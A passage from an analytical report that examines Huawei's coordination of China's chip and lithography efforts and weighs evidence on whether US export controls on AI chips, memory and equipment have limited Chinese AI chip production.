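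The main machine in this effort comes from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company spun out of the Shenzhen equipment maker SiCarrier. SiCarrier is also listed as a Yuliangsheng shareholder, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025). Both companies are among the ten that US officials tied to Huawei in December 2024. The *Financial Times* has reported close technical and business ties between SiCarrier and Huawei, but Huawei denies any affiliation. The report and the denial could both be true if Huawei works closely with SiCarrier but owns no part of it.

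Huawei's investments in parts suppliers are harder to dispute. Its venture capital arm, called Hubble in English and Habo in Chinese, dates from 2019 and invested in 28 chip-related companies in 2021, according to Hmaidi. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) identifies two Hubble investments that matter for lithography: Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics, and Beijing RSLaser, which develops DUV light sources. Chinese suppliers are furthest behind in these two parts. A second Huawei-backed fund, Shenzhen Yuanzhi Xinghuo, has also invested in Zhiqi.

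The suppliers have not caught up yet. Yuliangsheng's lithography machine reportedly uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which told the *Financial Times* that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Sources suggested the lenses could have come from the second-hand market. SMIC and Huawei are both testing the machine, Huawei on its own production lines, but so far on simpler chips than the AI processors it is meant for. SMIC and other leading foundries still rely on ASML, which made 14 percent of its system sales in China in the second quarter of 2026.

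It is less clear that Huawei is in charge of production. Yuliangsheng's machine uses immersion DUV, in which a layer of water between the lens and the wafer allows finer patterns. Fanny Potkin reported for Reuters in July 2026 (*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*) that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, was leading mass production of such machines and had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, China's older lithography company. Aishengna's role rests on one anonymous source, but corporate records support part of the account, showing that its only two shareholders are state-owned and that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

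The production figures also conflict. Potkin cites a report in *The Information* of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while the *Financial Times* expected Yuliangsheng to produce 12 by the end of 2026. The reporters may be counting different things, such as prototypes and machines for delivery. JP Morgan analysts cautioned that making a few machines is very different from making ones that can run reliably in mass production. If Potkin's source is right, a state-owned company builds the machines, while Huawei finances suppliers and tests the results. Huawei would still be coordinating the work, but with less control than the *Financial Times* report alone suggests.

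Huawei has a similar role in China's attempt to build an EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a secure Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. By December the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team used parts from older ASML machines and had particular trouble obtaining optics as precise as those Zeiss makes for ASML.

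Two people with knowledge of the project and a third source told Reuters that Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers. Four people familiar with Huawei's operations said it is involved at every step, from chip design and equipment to finished phones. It has posted staff to fabs and research centres around the country, and keeps teams apart so that few employees know how far the work extends. Two ASML employees in the Netherlands said Huawei recruiters had approached them.

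These sources seem to have had closer access to Chinese chipmaking than most people who talk about it. Reuters also examined patents, government recruitment policies and auction listings, which support parts of the story but not the account of Huawei's role. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Yu has an interest in making China's prospects look good, but his remark fits the earlier report that a project exists. Until the project succeeds, Chinese fabs have to keep making their most advanced chips with DUV.

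The evidence that Huawei coordinates China's chip effort comes from investments, people close to the projects and the judgement of US officials. The claims about its fabs rely much more on a few reports that other writers repeat. But most of the evidence of coordination concerns lithography. There is little evidence that Huawei organises the work of Naura and AMEC, two of China's leading equipment makers, apart from Allen's remark that AMEC belongs to a Huawei-led collaboration. Both companies won government favour in their own right in 2023.

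### Authority over policy

The Communist Party created a science and technology commission in March 2023, the same month the *Financial Times* reported on the five favoured companies. Ding Xuexiang, a close associate of President Xi Jinping, heads the commission. According to Reuters, Chinese state media have identified him as the person running the country's semiconductor strategy. The government runs the EUV project as part of that strategy.

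Huawei does have influence over China's chip effort. One of Reuters' sources said that Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress, but that doesn't mean he makes decisions for them. The 2023 policy also gave Huawei more say over state research, a privilege it shares with four other companies.

Officials have also given important jobs to others. They made SMEE responsible for lithography in 2003, long before Huawei needed it. Alibaba and Tencent are reportedly responsible for developing RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor follows, which China hopes will replace standards that depend on American technology. If Bloomberg's sources are right that Beijing ordered Huawei to lead in manufacturing, Huawei leads because officials chose it, and they could choose someone else. Lin made a similar point to the Financial Times in June 2026, after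 Huawei announced a way of stacking circuits to get more from older equipment. He said Huawei needed to prove the method worked, partly to show the government "that it isn't wasting money".

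## What does Huawei's output say about whether the controls work?

In a 2023 paper for CSIS that is mostly about phones, Allen wrote that if SMIC used its planned 7 nm capacity for AI chips instead of phone chips, it could make "perhaps 10 million per year even at low yields". In 2025 Huawei was producing a few hundred thousand. Part of the gap comes from Allen's assumptions, and part from shortages of machines and memory that the controls caused or made worse.

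### The estimate of ten million chips

Allen did not show his calculation, but he was discussing a capacity of 35,000 wafers a month, or 420,000 a year. Making ten million chips from a year's wafers would require about 24 working chips per wafer. At 50 percent yield, a wafer of phone processors gives 275 working chips. AI chips are far larger, so fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect.

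A rough calculation shows how much depends on those defects. Suppose an AI chip has eight times the area of the Mate 60 Pro's processor, which is close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A wafer has room for about 60 of them. If defects fall at random, the large chip escapes them only when eight phone-sized areas all do, so the phone processor's yield has to be raised to the eighth power:

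- At 86 percent, the yield implied by SemiAnalysis's defect rate: 0.86⁸ = 30 percent, or about 7.5 million chips a year
- At 50 percent, the yield Allen's sources gave: 0.5⁸ = 0.4 percent, or fewer than 100,000 chips a year

The second result is too pessimistic because some phone processors fail for reasons other than defects, and AI chips have spare circuits, so a manufacturer can switch off faulty parts and sell the rest. Still, making ten million chips a year required a better manufacturing process than Allen implies with "even at low yields".

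The ten million figure also depended on SMIC reaching its planned capacity and making no phone chips, but Huawei's phone plans for 2024 alone needed more 7 nm wafers than SMIC was processing in 2023. The figure is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire collects the main estimates for 2025 and makes his own assumptions for 2026. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a reported figure for only Huawei's newest chips, probably for 2026.

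| Year | Finished AI chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 200,000 | US Commerce Department, for all of China |
| 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| Probably 2026 | 750,000 | Perry World House, newest chips only |
| 2026 | 1 million | McGuire's median assumption |
| 2026 | 2 million | McGuire's high assumption |

The 2025 estimates are 2 to 4 percent of Allen's figure. McGuire's high assumption for 2026, which he deliberately made generous to Huawei, is a fifth of Allen's figure. But output seems to be growing quickly. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend chips in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is four-fifths of what the Commerce Department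 expected all of China to make in 2025.

### What limits production

A lack of lithography machines does not seem to be SMIC's main problem at 7 nm. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, his written testimony to a House committee that April, reports that before the Dutch controls took effect, SMIC had bought enough Dutch DUV machines to process 85,000 wafers a month at its two advanced fabs. Industry sources told him that SMIC lacked American equipment for etching, depositing and inspecting layers.

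SMIC reportedly obtained that equipment inside China. US rules barred some types of equipment from the whole country, but others only from certain buyers and uses. SiEn, Pensun and a Huawei fab in Dongguan could therefore buy machines that SMIC could not. SiEn and Pensun told American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm, and denied any affiliation with Huawei. According to Allen's sources, the two companies had bought more machines than they could use, in case of future controls, and sold the surplus to SMIC in a deal completed in early 2025. SMIC then expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of that year.

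This account is far more specific than the 2023 rumours of diversion, though it also relies on unnamed sources. If it is right, a control based on the buyer's identity fails once the buyer resells the machine to a neighbour.

High-bandwidth memory was probably a tighter limit than machines in 2025. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that year but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it could not get enough memory. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip at the time, combines two dies, so 300,000 of them would have used 600,000 dies and left 900,000 without memory. The December 2024 restriction on this memory is the US measure most clearly linked to a shortfall in Ascend chips.

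Huawei has since started designing its own memory for the Ascend 950 series, which it introduced in 2026, but has disclosed little about how much it can make. The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the price of one version, the 950DT, by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce.

Many of the dies in Huawei's earlier chips came from Taiwan. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says TSMC made about 3 million 7 nm dies for a Chinese company acting as Huawei's proxy, and blames TSMC for failing to do basic checks on its customer. McGuire dates the production to 2023 and 2024. The dies would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs, nearly four times the highest estimate of 2025 output. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in Huawei's 910-series chips. In that case, the 2025 estimates mostly reflect how fast Huawei could combine a stockpile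 of Taiwanese dies with scarce memory, and reveal little about SMIC.

That stockpile was a serious failure of the controls. RAND equates it to about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, while even high estimates of smuggling are usually in the tens of thousands. But the stockpile is finite, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department limited advanced foundry production to approved customers. Allen thought this would probably stop Chinese AI companies from using TSMC through shell companies again.

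### How Ascend compares with Nvidia

From company product plans published in 2025, McGuire calculates that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. He expects the ratio to reach seventeen in the second half of 2027. He measures power by total processing performance, which combines the speed of a chip's arithmetic with the precision of the numbers it handles. By this measure, the two Ascend 950 chips that Huawei planned for 2026 were weaker than its 910C. McGuire suggests that Chinese fabs may have been struggling to make the more powerful design.

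Memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can feed data to the processor, also matters, particularly for running finished models. Under Huawei's 2025 plan, its first chip to beat Nvidia's H200 on either computing power or bandwidth would be the Ascend 960, due in the last quarter of 2027. Nvidia has already followed the H200 with the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

Huawei has since brought its plan forward. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company split the Ascend 960 into two chips and moved the version for training AI models three quarters earlier, which would mean early 2027. Huawei also promises that each generation will have twice the computing power of the last. These are company claims about unreleased products, and Peddie notes that some of the numbers still need a datasheet to support them. At the event where it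 announced the changes, Huawei acknowledged that it could not meet demand.

Huawei has two main ways to compensate for its older manufacturing technology. One is LogicFolding, its method of stacking circuits, which should fit more circuits into a chip without printing finer lines. Huawei has not yet shown that the method works at scale. If the layers come from separate wafers, each chip will also use more of SMIC's limited capacity.

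Huawei also connects more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and its Atlas 950 SuperPod links 8,192 Ascend 950s, while Nvidia's comparable racks hold 72 chips. Huawei says it will soon be able to link 100,000. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan thinks such systems, along with better packaging and software, are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia. But a cluster of 100,000 chips would use half of what the Commerce Department thought China made in 2025. McGuire calculates that, even on his generous assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPods by 2027, against almost 300,000 Nvidia racks.

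Chinese developers' choices suggest that Ascend is good enough for some work. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, but use more domestic chips to run them. Software is part of the reason they still rely on Nvidia. Allen told Congress that a company like DeepSeek would probably need several years to move all its work from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to Huawei's equivalent.

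### Did the controls give Huawei a market?

Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, claimed in September 2026 that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report on his remarks, adds that Huawei finds Nvidia's Chinese market share hard to establish. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon are likely to dominate the country's AI servers, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take 90% of sales. These outside forecasts make Xu's claim plausible, but Nvidia is easier to outsell because its best products are banned.

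Some critics say this shift shows that the controls backfired. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Brookings' *Ball game's over* treats the Chinese market as already lost to American chip companies. It warns that extending controls to third countries, or restricting Chinese AI models and memory chips, would mainly isolate American firms. The Commerce Department nevertheless extended the controls in November 2026, with a rule to stop Chinese companies from leasing Nvidia computing power in other countries.

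In Allen's more conditional version of the argument, Chinese buyers will switch to Ascend once the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy become weak enough. The first round of controls did not weaken them enough. Government sources told Allen that officials in 2022 expected Chinese customers to be left with the V100, a chip from 2017, because they thought Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. Instead, Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s to slow the links between them. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over the next year exceeded $9 billion.

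The H200 is a better test because the United States loosened its controls to allow the sale of a stronger chip. By McGuire's figures, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy before. President Trump announced the change in December 2025, and a rule followed in January. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) lists some of the rule's conditions, including independent testing in the United States and customer screening by the Chinese purchaser.

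Companies sought licences for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to congressional records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The total sought may overstate real demand, since Nvidia's applications named two firms that the committee's chairman called fake. But the large Chinese technology companies wanted H200s even though Ascend chips were available, as one would expect from Allen's argument.

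But Beijing limited their choice by restricting imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be only $4,000 a chip if it covered all 600,000. Either most of the revenue falls outside that quarter or the count is too high. Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, without explaining why.

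So the Chinese government now protects Huawei's market, as American controls do. McGuire had argued that Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. Its restrictions on the much better H200 make that less likely, unless it is holding out for Blackwell. They also weaken the claim that American controls alone gave Huawei its market, and make it less likely that relaxing those controls would win the market back for American chipmakers.

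### The case that the controls bind

McGuire, a former US official, draws the opposite conclusion from Huawei's growth. He multiplies each company's chip output by the power of its chips. On his median assumptions, the total computing power Huawei produced in 2025 was less than 3 percent of Nvidia's, and he expects that share to fall to 1 percent by 2027. On his high assumptions, it falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. Huawei's stated strategy is to make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but by these figures it makes far too few to do so.

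The shortages of memory and equipment and the 60 percent price rise support McGuire's view. His exact percentages are less certain, because they depend on product plans that Huawei has already changed and on Nvidia continuing to expand. Nvidia's output is also a demanding standard, because Nvidia supplies the whole world. Huawei's output could fall as a share of Nvidia's even while the number of chips available to Chinese companies grows rapidly.

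The Republican chairmen of two House committees have made a claim with more evidence behind it, though most of that evidence is secret. In April 2026, after a classified briefing from the CIA and other agencies, they stated that controls on chips and equipment "have strengthened America's advantage" (House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026)). Outsiders cannot check what the agencies told them, and both men were already calling for stricter controls.

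A chip shortage does not necessarily lead to weak AI models. DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, yet Allen judged the company's January 2025 models comparable to the best American ones from the previous summer, a lag of roughly half a year. Chinese companies had also obtained Nvidia chips by buying them before each rule took effect, renting them abroad and smuggling them. Huawei's output is therefore a much better measure of how well the equipment and memory controls work than of how far China is behind in AI.

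### What China might have built without controls

Nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls, but three pieces of evidence help. McGuire estimates that if the rules were relaxed and China imported 3 million H200s in 2026, it would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The 3 million figure is plausible, since companies applied for 3.4 million chips.

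The second piece of evidence is that Huawei, while hiding its identity, obtained about 3 million dies from TSMC in roughly two years with the controls in force. Without the controls, it could presumably have ordered openly, in larger numbers and on better processes than 7 nm. SMIC would probably have had EUV machines. Industry sources told Allen that in early 2020 ASML was ready to ship them and SMIC was planning to develop its process with European research laboratories, including IMEC in Belgium.

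TSMC was making Ascend chips from 2019, before the rules cut Huawei off, but Nvidia still had an estimated 95 percent of Chinese AI chip sales in 2022. Without controls, Chinese companies would probably have much more computing power today and buy most of it from Nvidia. Huawei would have better chips but fewer customers forced to use them. China's drive for self-sufficiency began before 2019 and would have continued, but Chinese fabs would have had less reason to accept inferior local machines. The controls could therefore have helped Huawei in its home market, as the critics argue, and still reduced China's total supply, as McGuire argues.

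### Early and joint controls on equipment

Allen's position lies between the two. In his March 2025 CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he accepts that DeepSeek's success partly reflects failures in how the United States had applied its controls. He thinks the controls can still help if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. On both counts, he writes, controls "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts".

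The record on equipment fits his 2023 argument for acting early and with allies. The Netherlands blocked EUV exports before China had received any machines, and SMIC is still refining its 7 nm technology. The controls on advanced DUV machines came after SMIC had bought enough for 85,000 wafers a month. The rules on American etching and inspection tools varied by buyer, and SMIC reportedly obtained the tools from other Chinese companies. EUV machines are also much harder to replace than most other equipment, so timing and cooperation don't fully explain why blocking them was more effective.

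Congress is considering a bill along these lines, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. A House committee approved it on 22 April 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for a group of chip export bills on 3 December, according to a Politico item quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to add three bills, including the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill. Neither chamber had passed the combined package by 4 December. One of the other two bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would extend Huawei's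 protection from Nvidia's best products.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Servicing may matter more at 7 nm, because SMIC already owns many machines and needs to keep them running. But negotiators replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission. The bill would also give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Chinese buyers used a similar delay in 2023 to stock up on Dutch and Japanese equipment.
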